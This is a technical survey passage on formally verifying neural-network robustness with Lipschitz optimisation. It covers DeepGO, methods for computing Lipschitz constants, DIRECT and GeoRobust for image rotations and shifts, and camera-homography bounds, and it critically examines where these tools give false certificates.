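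For one image of a zero, the first network was 99.95% confident in the right label. DeepGO found that no change to one particular patch could lower this below 74.36%, to within a tolerance of 0.05. The label cannot change because its confidence stays above 50%. For an image of a nine, one network's confidence stayed above 94%, while another's fell to 1.8% and the label became an eight. A gradient attack might have found that failure, but it could not have proved the 94% lower bound.

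Eight pixels are 4% of such an image. Ruan and colleagues say DeepGO can be applied to networks with millions of neurons, while rival methods could handle only hundreds or thousands. That contrast no longer holds, given the size of the networks in the 2026 competition.

### When K is only an estimate

The product of layer norms can be so large that the search never finishes. Ruan and colleagues therefore suggest estimating K again at each step, from the slopes between neighbouring evaluated points:

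K = η · (the steepest slope seen so far), with η > 1

They argue that this does not affect convergence, because the estimate eventually exceeds the true Lipschitz constant as the points fill the interval. But the search stops after finitely many points, possibly before sampling the steepest part of the function.

A third small network shows the danger:

g(x) = 0.5 − 7 · ReLU(x − 0.2) + 14 · ReLU(x − 0.3) − 7 · ReLU(x − 0.4)

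Between 0 and 1, g is flat at 0.5 except for a dip between 0.2 and 0.4, which reaches −0.2 at x = 0.3. It therefore violates the requirement that g stay positive. The search first evaluates g at 0 and 1 and gets 0.5 both times. The steepest slope so far is 0, so the new estimate of K is 0 for any η. Both bounds are then 0.5, and because the gap between them is zero, the search reports that the requirement holds with a margin of 0.5.

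Setting a minimum for K helps only if the minimum is high enough. With K fixed at 2, which was safe for w, the search evaluates g at 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75. The point 0.25 is on the side of the dip, where g is 0.15, but the search still produces a false lower bound of 0.075. With K = 7, the true limit, it reaches the bottom of the dip by its eleventh evaluation and returns a counterexample.

No rule for estimating K from the evaluated values can remove the problem, because for any finite set of points at which a function looks flat, another function has the same values there and a narrow dip in between. In *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021) assume a known K for this kind of search, and take their results to suggest that no algorithm can adapt to an unknown K and still certify its answer. *Certificate-Guided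 Pruning for Stochastic Lipschitz Optimization* (2026) studies a method that keeps doubling its estimate of K, and whose certificates are guaranteed to be valid only once the estimate has reached the true constant.

With an estimated Lipschitz constant K, DeepGO is a falsification method that also produces a plausible lower bound. The counterexamples it finds are real, which anyone can confirm by running the network on them. GeoRobust, a later tool, searches without K.

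### Computing K soundly

The proof holds only if K is derived from the weights. The 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* says that the product of layer norms takes little compute but is typically a loose bound. LipSDP, from 2019, gives a tighter bound by solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices. The program grows with the depth of the network. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that a faster variant, ECLipsE, gives a bound nearly as tight. CLEVER estimates K from a sample of slopes, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that such estimates are often tight but provide no formal certificate.

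K can be computed exactly for small networks. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) does this by branch and bound for networks made of linear pieces, such as those with ReLUs. Within each piece the slope is a fixed matrix, and K is the largest norm among these matrices. The algorithm starts with the whole input region and bounds the norm using the states each neuron could be in. It then splits the region according to the state of one undecided neuron, and discards parts whose upper bound is below a norm it has already found. If it stops early, its current upper bound is still a sound value for K.

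Splittgerber tested it on small tables of data, with ReLU networks and with networks that sort pairs of numbers instead of clipping them.

| Data and activation | Hidden neurons | Product of norms | Exact K | Time for exact K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, ReLU | 32 | 14.27 | 11.21 | 21 s |
| Abalone, sorting | 32 | 10.41 | 4.49 | 6 min |
| Wine, sorting | 48 | 6.10 | 4.23 | 6 min |
| Bike sharing, ReLU | 44 | 30,848 | 10,802 | 10.9 h |

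The exact computation of K had not finished after 24 hours for the bike-sharing data's sorting network, or after 12 hours for the wine data's ReLU network with 48 hidden neurons. Computing K exactly thus reintroduces the dependence on the number of neurons that DeepGO avoids. A smaller input region reduces the computation time. For the wine network in the table, restricting every input to between −0.1 and 0.1 cut the time to 5 seconds and K to 3.32. Verification usually concerns a small region, so a local constant is often enough.

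The experiments also show that a theoretically sound method can return an invalid bound. On the bike-sharing ReLU network, two versions of LipSDP did not converge, and the third gave a supposed upper bound of 5,895, which is little more than half the true Lipschitz constant.

*Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) shows that computing the exact Lipschitz constant becomes intractable as the number of inputs grows, even for very simple networks whose output is a convex function of the input. This suggests that faster computers will not remove the difficulty. Computing the constant to a fixed accuracy is manageable when there are few inputs, which is also where DeepGO works best.

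Even the product of norms, which takes little computation, is easy to get wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined an earlier certifier that computed each norm by power iteration. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose, then measures how much the matrix stretches the result. Since the matrix stretches no vector by more than its norm, the estimate approaches the norm from below, and a K computed from it may be too small. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It replaces the matrix M by MᵀM several times, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and undoes the repeated squaring with further roots.

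The matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has spectral norm 2. Power iteration from the vector (1, 1) gives 1.58 and then 1.96, while Gram iteration gives 2.24 and then 2.03. Only Gram iteration is safe to stop at any step, because its estimates are never below the true norm.

The earlier certifier also had programming errors. Tobler and colleagues built a network for which it certified 98.42% of 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust, then found adversarial examples for 8,682 of those certified images. They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against a specification. The replacement computes K and issues certificates using exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers, which avoids rounding errors in those steps. The proof still assumes some standard mathematical facts and treats the network itself as a function on real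 numbers.

For each image, this certifier runs the network once, without any search, and checks whether the winning label's lead over every other label exceeds K times the permitted change, using a separate K for each pair of labels. This is equivalent to a saw-tooth with a single tooth, and it works when training has kept K small. On a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, the certifier proved 95.74% of the test images robust to changes of length 0.3. Attacks showed that the true figure could be at most 1.72 percentage points higher. Each check took about 8 milliseconds once the program had computed the constants. For a classifier of small colour photographs, computing the constants took hours. That network classified 57.7% of the images correctly, and only 35.95% were both correctly classified and certified. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms.

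### How few evaluations can certify a minimum

A true K makes the proof sound, but the number of evaluations may still be out of reach. Bachoc and colleagues work out how many any algorithm needs if it knows only K and the values it has evaluated. Translated from maxima to minima, the number for d inputs is roughly proportional to

∫ dx / (m(x) − m* + ε)^d

where the integral runs over the input region, m is the margin and m* its minimum. The result leaves room for a factor that depends on K and d, and for a logarithm of the tolerance. Regions where the margin is close to its minimum make the integral large, while regions where it is much higher add little.

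A tolerance just below m* is enough to reach a verdict, and the denominator is then roughly m(x)^d. The number of evaluations therefore depends on how much of the region has a small margin. Suppose the margin is 0.1 everywhere and K = 1, with distance measured by the largest change to any single input. Each evaluation then covers a cube with sides of 0.2. If every input runs from 0 to 1, two inputs need at least 25 evaluations, eight need at least 390,625, and the 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 digit image need at least 5⁷⁸⁴.

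Flat functions are the hardest to certify, even though every point on them is a minimum. An algorithm could find a minimum with one evaluation, but proving it requires ruling out a lower value everywhere else. Bachoc and colleagues show that these extra evaluations are needed even when the algorithm is given the exact function, because its certificate has to hold for every function consistent with the evaluated values and the Lipschitz constant K.

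Their lower limit applies when K is strictly larger than the true constant, as it nearly always is. They also give an algorithm, c.DOO, that reaches the limit up to the logarithm. It divides the region into cells, evaluates one point in each, and splits the cell with the most promising bound. Choosing the next cell takes little time, whereas in many dimensions the original saw-tooth method has to solve a hard geometric problem to find each new tip. Speeding up this step cannot reduce the number of evaluations. To do that, a verifier has to use information beyond the network's values and K, such as what the neurons do on each part of the region.

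### DeepTRE and DeepAgn

DeepTRE, which Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced as L0-TRE in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, computes how many pixels of an image can change, each to any value, before the label changes. It tries each pixel, then each pair, then each triple, evaluating a grid of values for each on a graphics processor. If no combination of t pixels changes the label, t becomes the lower bound. For the upper bound, the tool combines the most damaging changes until the label flips, then removes the unnecessary ones. On 5,300 digit images of 14 × 14 pixels, the average was about 2.1 pixels, and the estimate after the first round, which took less than 0.1 seconds per image, was already 1.97. The computation grows quickly with image size, since a 28 × 28 image has 306,936 pairs and about 80 million triples. A grid can also miss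 a dip between its points. The Lipschitz constant limits how deep such a dip can be, but the algorithm as described only compares labels at the grid points, so its lower bound is proven only where the margin exceeds that limit.

DeepAgn, by Zhang and colleagues, extends DeepGO to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. For a sequence of fixed length, the loop can be unrolled into an ordinary chain of layers, so these networks are Lipschitz too. The tool repeats the search for different amounts of permitted change to find the largest safe one, called the safe radius. In one test it varied seven of the 8,000 values in a sound recording and found that the label was safe up to a change of 0.1591 in each. Making the sequences longer had little effect on the running time, but adding pixels increased it exponentially. DeepAgn needs only the network's confidence values, so it can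 be used without access to the weights. Computing K layer by layer requires the weights, so DeepAgn instead estimates K from slopes, using DeepGO's rule. When Zhang and colleagues set K by hand, K = 0.1 gave a false safe radius. Every value from 1 upwards gave the correct one, but the search took longer as K grew.

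## GeoRobust: searching for the worst rotation, shift and scaling of an image

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes nearly every pixel, and DeepGO cannot search over that many inputs. But the angle alone determines all of those changes. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) searches over parameters such as this angle instead of over pixels. Its tool, GeoRobust, varies up to four parameters of an image: rotation, horizontal shift, vertical shift and scale. It treats the network as a black box, using only the output for each transformed image.

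Limits on how much each pixel may change are a poor way to describe rotation, shift and scaling. If a picture consists of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel inverts every pixel. A limit loose enough to allow this shift would also allow every other picture.

Write θ for the parameters, Θ for their allowed ranges and T_θ(x) for the transformed image. The specification is then

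for every θ in Θ, m(T_θ(x)) > 0

and the optimiser minimises the margin over θ. Wang and colleagues prove that the transformation is Lipschitz in θ, so the margin is too if the network is. Each pixel of the transformed image takes its value from a point in the original, usually one that falls between four pixels, and the program averages those four according to their distance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, moving the point sideways by one pixel changes the average by at most 1. The point itself can move only so fast: at 112 pixels from the centre, it moves about 2 pixels per degree of rotation. This shows that some Lipschitz constant K exists. GeoRobust never computes it, because its search method, DIRECT, works without one.

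### How DIRECT chooses where to look

DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles", dates from 1993. Jones and Martins (2020), in *The DIRECT algorithm*, review it and its many variants; Donald Jones is one of its inventors. The search goes as follows:

1. Rescale every parameter so that its allowed range runs from 0 to 1. The parameters now form a unit cube, whose centre in GeoRobust is the unaltered image. Evaluate the margin there.
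2. Choose which boxes to split. At the start the cube is the only box.
3. In each chosen box, evaluate two new points along each of the longest sides, one on either side of the centre and a third of the side length away from it. Then cut the box into thirds along those sides, so that every evaluated point is the centre of its own box. Cut first along the side with the lowest new value, which gives the most promising new points the largest boxes.
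4. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Step 2 removes the need to know the Lipschitz constant K. Let c be the centre of a box and d the greatest distance from c to any point in the box. With a known K, an ordinary Lipschitz search would split the box with the lowest bound, m(c) − K · d. DIRECT splits every box that would have the lowest bound for some positive K. Jones and Martins call these boxes "potentially optimal". A small K favours boxes with a low value at the centre, and a large K favours big boxes, so each round mixes local refinement with exploration. The bound must also be lower than the best value so far by a small fraction, which stops the search from wasting evaluations on tiny boxes.

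The function g from the previous section illustrates the rule. It equals 0.5 except between x = 0.2 and x = 0.4, where it dips to −0.2 at x = 0.3.

| Round | Boxes split | Evaluations so far | Lowest value so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | the whole interval | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | all three thirds | 9 | −0.044 |
| 3 | the box around 0.278 | 11 | −0.096 |
| 4 | the boxes around 0.315 and 0.389 | 15 | −0.183 |

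After round 1 the three boxes have the same size and value, so DIRECT splits them all, and two of the new points, 0.278 and 0.389, fall in the dip. In round 4 it splits two boxes of different sizes. The box around 0.315 has the lower value, −0.096, and the lowest bound for any K below 14. The box around 0.389 has a value of 0.422 but is three times as wide, and it has the lowest bound for any K above 14. DIRECT splits both because it doesn't use the true K, which is 7.

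Every box is eventually split. When K is large enough, a box's size outweighs its value, so the box with the lowest value among the largest boxes is always potentially optimal. Each round therefore splits at least one box of the largest size. There are only finitely many of these, so they eventually run out and the next size down becomes the largest. As the search continues, the evaluated points come arbitrarily close to every point in the cube, and if the margin is continuous, the lowest value found approaches the global minimum.

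### Why four parameters are manageable

The same reasoning gives a rate of convergence. The lowest value found can exceed the global minimum by at most K times the size of the largest remaining box. According to Wang and colleagues' theorem, after T rounds with n parameters the excess is below

K / (T + 1)^(1/n)

so reaching a tolerance of ε takes at most on the order of (K/ε)^n rounds. Here K is the steepest rate of change across the unit cube. With K/ε = 10, that is about 10 rounds for one parameter and 10,000 for four. Searching the 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 image directly would give an exponent of 150,528.

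Even with only four parameters, the limit is 100 million rounds if K/ε is 100. In their tests on large photographs, Wang and colleagues stopped after at most 150 rounds. For four parameters, the theorem then guarantees only that the best value found is within 0.29K of the minimum. If K = 2, the smallest margin could still be 0.57 lower than the best value found. Halving the range of all four parameters halves K and divides the worst-case number of rounds by 16.

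In practice DIRECT often gets close much sooner. Jones and Martins judge that it usually performs well with up to six variables, but they also show that the number of evaluations can rise quickly. On a standard test function with two variables, DIRECT came within 1% of the minimum after 51 evaluations, but it needed 839 when they added a third variable that had no effect on the function. In *Global Truncated Loss Minimization for Robust and Threshold-Resilient Geometric Estimation*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fitted camera positions and similar quantities to noisy data. They found DIRECT very efficient with one variable but as slow as plain branch and bound with two or more.

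### More boxes per round

DIRECT was designed for functions that are slow to compute, so it keeps the number of evaluations low. But a graphics processor can run a network on a batch of images in little more time than on one, so GeoRobust splits more boxes per round and evaluates all the new points together.

For each box, DIRECT's rule defines a range of K in which that box's bound is lower than that of any larger or smaller box. Wang and colleagues use the width of this range as the box's score. Ordinary DIRECT considers only the box with the lowest value at each size, while GeoRobust takes up to α (usually two) of the highest-scoring boxes at each size. Ordinary DIRECT would have selected some of these a few rounds later. In a test on one large network, the search found the worst transformation in fewer rounds with a higher α but needed many more evaluations.

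GeoRobust also measures a box by half its longest side instead of by the distance from its centre to its corners. Boxes then come in fewer sizes, so the search spends less effort on large boxes and refines good solutions faster. Jones and Martins warn that this can hurt performance on very difficult functions, where exploration matters most. GeoRobust stops splitting a box once it reaches a minimum size. With the usual limit of six cuts per parameter, the smallest boxes span about 0.05° of a 40° rotation range.

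### Comparisons with smoothing, grids and random picking

Wang and colleagues first tested one parameter at a time, on classifiers trained by the developers of TSS. TSS uses randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over random changes to the input. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note that smoothing gives only probabilistic certificates. The table lists the share of images that each method counted as correctly classified and robust. The grid search counted a correctly classified image as robust if none of 2,000 evenly spaced parameter values changed its label. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories.

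| Images and allowed change | GeoRobust | TSS | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotation up to 50° | 98.2% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Digits, scaling up to 30% | 99.2% | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 74.8% | 70.6% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 30° | 66.4% | 63.6% | 66.4% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 30% | 63.4% | 58.8% | 63.4% |

GeoRobust ran the network 244 times per image on average, and took 0.18 seconds for a digit and about 0.7 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. However, its lead over TSS compares counts made by different criteria. TSS counts an image only when it can issue a certificate, while GeoRobust counts an image when its own estimate of the lower bound is positive. For transformations with one parameter, the agreement with the grid is better evidence that these estimates are accurate, although the grid also contains only a finite set of points.

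The next comparison used ResNet50, a standard network with 26 million weights, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. (It omitted TSS because Wang and colleagues could not get its ImageNet classifiers to work properly; one that should have classified 46.2% of images correctly classified only 20.8% correctly on their machine.) The images could rotate by up to 20°, shift by up to 22.4 pixels in each direction and change in scale by up to 10%. ResNet50 classified 74% of the unchanged images correctly.

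| Allowed changes | Parameters | GeoRobust | Random picking | Grid search | Network runs per image, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1 | 58% | 58% | 58% | 667; 2,000; 2,000 |
| Scaling | 1 | 59% | 59% | 59% | 679; 2,000; 2,000 |
| Shift | 2 | 57% | 57% | 59% | 1,046; 4,000; 5,000 |
| Rotation, scaling | 2 | 54% | 56% | 56% | 1,096; 4,000; 5,000 |
| Rotation, shift | 3 | 46% | 51% | 49% | 1,187; 6,000; 10,000 |
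| Scaling, shift | 3 | 57% | 60% | 57% | 1,170; 6,000; 10,000 |
| All | 4 | 46% | 49% | 46% | 1,295; 8,000; 100,000 |

A lower percentage is supposed to mean a better search, because a method that finds more failures leaves fewer images without one. GeoRobust took 2.4 to 4.5 seconds per image. With all four parameters, random picking took 19 seconds and grid search took 251.

GeoRobust has no lead over random picking with one parameter, and a lead of only three percentage points with four. Random picking does well because few images fail only in a tiny part of the parameter space. If an image's failures fill 0.04% of that space, 8,000 random draws have a 96% chance of hitting at least one. With so few parameters, global optimisation therefore mainly saves time in finding failures. Unlike random picking, it could also provide a lower bound on the margin, but this is useful only if the bound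 is valid.

Even the three points are hard to interpret. With random picking and grid search, an image drops out only when the method finds a failure. With GeoRobust, it also drops out when the estimated lower bound is zero or less, even if no failure exists. An overly cautious estimate would therefore make GeoRobust appear to search better than it does.

### When an image counts as "verified"

GeoRobust estimates its lower bound as

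m(c₀) − K̂ · r₀

where c₀ is the centre of the box with the lowest value so far, r₀ is half the sum of that box's side lengths, and K̂ is the steepest slope seen so far between neighbouring evaluated points. If the result is positive, GeoRobust reports the image as verified. Wang and colleagues credit their tool with a guaranteed lower bound, but they attach a condition to the formula: the box around c₀ must contain the global minimum.

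The formula can also give a false lower bound when K is estimated. After the first round on g, it gives the same false bound of 0.5 as DeepGO's rule.

Even if K were known, the formula could wrongly count an image as verified, because it uses only the best box. Suppose K is 3 and the best box has a value of 0.10 and a half-width of 1/54. The formula gives about 0.04, so the image counts as verified. But if another box has a value of 0.30 and a half-width of 1/6, the margin in that box could be as low as −0.20. A proof needs a true K and the lowest bound over all the boxes. GeoRobust's estimate becomes reliable once the search has converged, but without K the user cannot tell when that has happened.

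Jones and Martins describe a case where the best box found so far is the wrong one for a long time. They ran DIRECT on a two-variable function with many valleys, without the rule that excludes boxes whose possible improvement is below a minimum. After 415 evaluations, 255 of the points lay around a valley that was not the deepest. One of the deepest valleys was close by, in a larger box with a poor value at its centre. With the rule switched on, DIRECT still needed 2,933 evaluations to locate the minimum accurately, close to GeoRobust's limit of 3,000.

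The minimum-improvement rule requires an improvement proportional to the best value so far, so it requires almost none when that value is close to zero. Jones and Martins point out that the search can then get stuck refining a poor local minimum. A verifier needs the rule in this case, because a small error can change the verdict when the margin is close to zero. GeoRobust's limit on box size reduces the wasted effort but doesn't make the bound any safer.

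Batten and colleagues prove robustness to rotation, shift, scaling and shearing. They compute bounds on every pixel that hold over the whole range of the transformation, then pass these bounds to a verifier that works through the network's layers. They tested this on digits and CIFAR-10, whose images are far smaller than ImageNet's.

### Eighteen ImageNet classifiers

Wang and colleagues also ran GeoRobust on 18 ImageNet classifiers, with all four parameters and the same ranges as before. Here they report the failures and the estimated lower bounds separately. The difference between the two is the share of images that GeoRobust neither found a failure for nor reported as verified.

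| Classifier | Weights (millions) | Correct on unaltered images | No failure found | Reported as verified | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large BEiT | 230 | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% | 7.4 |
| ResNet101 | 45 | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% | 6.0 |
| ResNet50 | 26 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% | 22.9 |
| Wide ResNet50 | 69 | 81.6% | 49.4% | 40.0% | 9.4 |
| Swin | 88 | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% | 21.4 |
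| ResNet34 | 22 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% | 1.6 |

Ordinary classifiers were fragile to modest changes. Even the best of the 18, Large BEiT, lost 20 percentage points. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, barely helped, raising the share without a failure from 28.2% to 30.6% for the Inception v3 network.

Wang and colleagues conclude that networks with more weights are more robust, and that adding layers helps more than widening them. Their results support this only weakly. Across all 18 networks, the rank correlation between the number of weights and the share of images without a failure is only about 0.2, where 1 would mean that a larger network always did better. The larger network did do better in the two pairs that differ mainly in size, such as BEiT and Large BEiT. The conclusion about width rests on a single wide network. That network did worse than ResNet50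 on failures found but better on images reported as verified, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the measure used.

### A landing system

GeoRobust was first used on classifiers. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, later used it at Airbus on a system that estimates an aircraft's position from a camera image of the runway. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway, and a geometric solver calculates the position from them. The margin is 1,000 metres minus the error in the estimated position. The search varies the camera's roll angle, either alone or together with the contrast of the image.

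On 100 images, GeoRobust found more failures than random search or a gradient attack. The gradient attack often did worse than random search. When the roll could reach 10° and the contrast could vary moderately, the median error produced by the gradient attack levelled off at about 500 metres, while GeoRobust's passed 1,000 metres within two seconds. Within 2,600 metres of the runway, rolls of around 15° were enough to make the system fail on more than 90% of the images. These results support using GeoRobust to falsify a system with several stages, which a verifier that accepts only network layers could not handle directly.

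Theau and Ducoffe go further and describe the search as discarding safe regions. They report that within ten rounds, the area that could contain the worst case shrinks by over 80%. But they measure the share of the space covered by the boxes that are potentially optimal in a given round. DIRECT discards nothing and may split a box that it passed over in an earlier round. In the run on g, the two boxes split in round 4 cover 15% of the interval. A second, deeper dip in g between 0.75 and 0.8 would lie in the other 85%, and none of the points evaluated by then would have revealed it.

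The convergence theorem does not fully apply to this system either, because the margin can jump at the angle where detection fails: Theau and Ducoffe set the error to 5,000 metres when the network misses the runway. They propose running exact verifiers on the small regions that GeoRobust identifies. This could confirm or rule out a failure inside those regions, but proving the landing system safe over the whole range of angles would also require checking the remaining 80%.

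## Camera movement: proving bounds on the image before checking the network

GeoRobust lacks a proven Lipschitz constant for the function from the rotation angle to the network's output, and for a large network such a constant is usually too big to be useful. But the first step of that function, which turns the angle into pixel values, is an explicit formula whose slope can be derived with calculus. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) applies global optimisation to that formula alone, for a camera that turns or moves. The method proves bounds on every pixel of the new picture, then passes these to a network verifier.

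They build on Batten and colleagues, who did this for rotation, shift, scaling and shearing. The drawback of dividing the work this way is that the verifier has to reason about every layer of the network (the next section explains how), so the networks are small. No image in either group's experiments is larger than 32 × 32 pixels.

### From camera position to pixel value

Seen from one side, a square road sign looks like a trapezium, because its nearer edge appears taller. No combination of rotating, shifting, scaling and shearing turns a square into that shape. If the scene is flat, a homography describes the change exactly. It takes each point (u, v) of the new picture to the point (u₀, v₀) of the original picture that shows the same spot on the sign:

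u₀ = (h₁u + h₂v + h₃) / (h₇u + h₈v + h₉)

v₀ = (h₄u + h₅v + h₆) / (h₇u + h₈v + h₉)

The nine numbers h₁ to h₉ depend on how the camera moved. The shared denominator accounts for depth, so parallel lines can converge, like the edges of a runway seen from the approach, while straight lines stay straight. If h₇ and h₈ are zero, the denominator is constant and the formula describes only the changes that Batten and colleagues already covered.

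Durand and colleagues work out the nine numbers for six movements: three turns (roll, pitch and yaw) and three shifts (forward, sideways and vertical). Roll is an ordinary rotation of the picture. For a level camera above flat ground, a sideways shift is a shear and a vertical shift is a stretch. So only pitch, yaw and forward movement need the division.

Yaw, a turn to the left or right, gives a simple formula for a pixel in the middle column:

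u₀ = x_c + f · tan(yaw)

Here x_c is the position of the middle column and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The point u₀ usually falls between pixels, so the program averages the neighbouring values, as GeoRobust does.

### Making a sampled bound sound

As the camera turns, the value of a single pixel follows an irregular curve. A network verifier can't use that curve directly, but it can use straight lines that stay below and above it. The method finds such lines in four steps:

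1. Evaluate the pixel at a few sample angles and fit a line below the sampled values, as close to them as possible on average. Between the samples the line may still rise above the curve.
2. Search the whole range for the largest violation, meaning the greatest height of the line above the curve. This is the saw-tooth search from DeepGO, turned upside down to find a maximum.
3. Lower the line by a proven upper bound on that violation. It now lies below the curve everywhere, so it is sound.
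4. Do the same for a line above the curve, repeat for every pixel, and pass all the lines to the verifier.

As an example with invented numbers, let yaw vary from 0° to 4°, take the pixel at the centre of the picture, and let f be 57.3 pixels. The source point moves right by almost exactly one pixel per degree. Along that row, the original picture has the values 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6. Sampling at 0°, 2° and 4° gives the line 0.2 + 0.1 · yaw.

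| Yaw | True pixel value | Fitted line | Violation (line minus value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (sampled) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1° | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 2° (sampled) | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 3° | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4° (sampled) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The line is a valid bound at all three samples but not at 3°. To bound the largest violation, the search needs a Lipschitz constant K for the violation. Neighbouring pixels in this row differ by at most 0.3 and the source point moves one pixel per degree, so the pixel value changes by at most 0.3 per degree. The line changes by 0.1 per degree. Adding the two rates gives K = 0.4.

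With this K, the evaluations at 0°, 2° and 4° allow a violation of up to 0.3 somewhere between them. Evaluating 1° and 3° reveals the violation of 0.2, and one more evaluation, at 3.5°, proves that no violation exceeds 0.25. If the tolerance is 0.05, the search can stop. Lowering the line by 0.25 gives 0.1 · yaw − 0.05, which is below the true value at every angle in the range. Lowering it by 0.2 might not be enough, because 0.2 is only the worst violation found so far.

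Leaving the slope of the line out of K would break the proof. K would then be 0.3, and the evaluation at 2° would seem to limit the violation at 3° to 0.1, when it is 0.2. The code of PWL, the tool of Batten and colleagues, contained this mistake. In a correction dated 23 April 2026, Durand and colleagues report adding the slope term and another term missing from the interpolation. Their version also checks angles that the earlier code skipped when it looked for the steepest slope. Bounds computed before these corrections may have been too tight in places. The published formulas for sideways movement are still inconsistent. The matrix in the supplement divides a term by the camera's height, but the coordinate formula derived from it divides the same term by the focal length. This may just be a misprint, but the proof applies to whichever formula the program uses.

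Still, others can check and correct a K derived from a formula. In *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, two of whom also worked on this paper, instead refine an estimate of a similar constant during the search. They acknowledge that the search may settle in a local minimum and wrongly report an image as robust.

### Why a sound bound can fail to prove a true property

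Suppose that the network's margin in this example is the pixel value minus 0.1. The true minimum is 0.1, at 0°, so the specification holds. But the lowered line is at −0.05 there. Even if the verifier uses the fact that pixel values are never negative, it has to allow for a pixel value of 0 and a margin of −0.1, so the proof fails.

Splitting the range fixes this. If the program treats 0° to 2° and 2° to 4° separately, with three samples in each, the line 0.2 + 0.2 · yaw fits the first half and a flat line at 0.3 fits the second. Neither line has a violation, so the program needs to lower each by no more than the tolerance of 0.05. The pixel is then at least 0.15 in the first half and 0.25 in the second, and the margin stays positive throughout.

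Batten and colleagues prefer to call the verifier only once, because each call takes a lot of computation. They don't split the range, and their lower bound is whichever of two lines is higher, instead of a single line. On 50 handwritten digits and a small convolutional network, this raised the share of images proved robust to a 10° rotation from 20% to 48%. For small shifts, the share rose from 0% to 32%.

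The same experiments show that a verifier can find a "counterexample" that no transformation of the image produces. They used VENUS, which is complete, but only for the set of images that the lines allow. When VENUS checked a two-layer network against small shears, it reported violations for 80% of the digits with single lines and 74% with two lines. The share proved robust rose from 20% to 26%. So for at least three of the 50 digits, the violation reported with single lines was an image that satisfied the lines but that no shear could produce. A user can check for this by applying the transformation at the reported parameter value and running the network on the result.

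More recent work favours splitting the range. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) uses single lines and replaces the step-by-step search for the largest violation with an even grid, which a graphics processor evaluates all at once. On digits rotated by up to 30° either way, with the range cut into ten pieces, its tool proved 86 of 100 images robust, fewer than the 91 published for PWL. With 60 pieces it proved 98, every image that the network classified correctly to begin with. This took 0.4 seconds per image, against a published 28.3 seconds for PWL, though on different hardware. With ten pieces, the proof had failed for the 12 additional images only because the bounds were too loose.

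### Five degrees and one metre

Durand and colleagues first compared their implementation with PWL on ordinary rotations, since PWL can't handle perspective. For rotations of up to 5° on CIFAR-10 pictures, the time to compute the bounds fell from 910 to 99 seconds per image, the 89% saving reported in the abstract. On digits the saving was 92%. For rotations of up to 20° the savings shrank to 40% and 60%. The implementation is faster because its search needs fewer splits and it processes pixels in parallel.

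The other headline figure, bounds that are 7% tighter, refers to the area between the lower and upper lines for 20° rotations on CIFAR-10. For 5° rotations, the improvement was about 1%. The bounds are tighter because they use two lines on each side of the curve, whereas PWL used two on only one side.

They then tested camera movement on networks from the VNN-COMP competition, using 100 images from each collection. Digits and CIFAR-10 thumbnails have no recorded camera position, so they chose a focal length that made the angles reasonable. The table lists the share of images that VENUS proved robust for one network per collection.

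| Camera movement | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, up to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Computing the bounds took 42 seconds for a digit and 31 minutes for a CIFAR-10 image. For traffic signs, the verifier took longer than computing the bounds, at almost 90 minutes per image, and it timed out on 178 of the 600 questions. On a wider CIFAR-10 network, it timed out on half of the yaw questions.

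The percentages are lower limits on how many images are robust, so they don't establish Durand and colleagues' conclusion that these networks can be highly vulnerable to camera movement. The remaining images include timeouts and cases where the lines may have been too loose. Looseness probably matters most for wide ranges, which the experiments did not split. For yaw on the digits, the share of images proved robust fell from 76% at 1° to 25% at 5° and zero at 10°. Repeating the 10° test in 1° pieces would show how much of that fall is due to the network. Demonstrating a vulnerability would require finding an angle at which the label changes.

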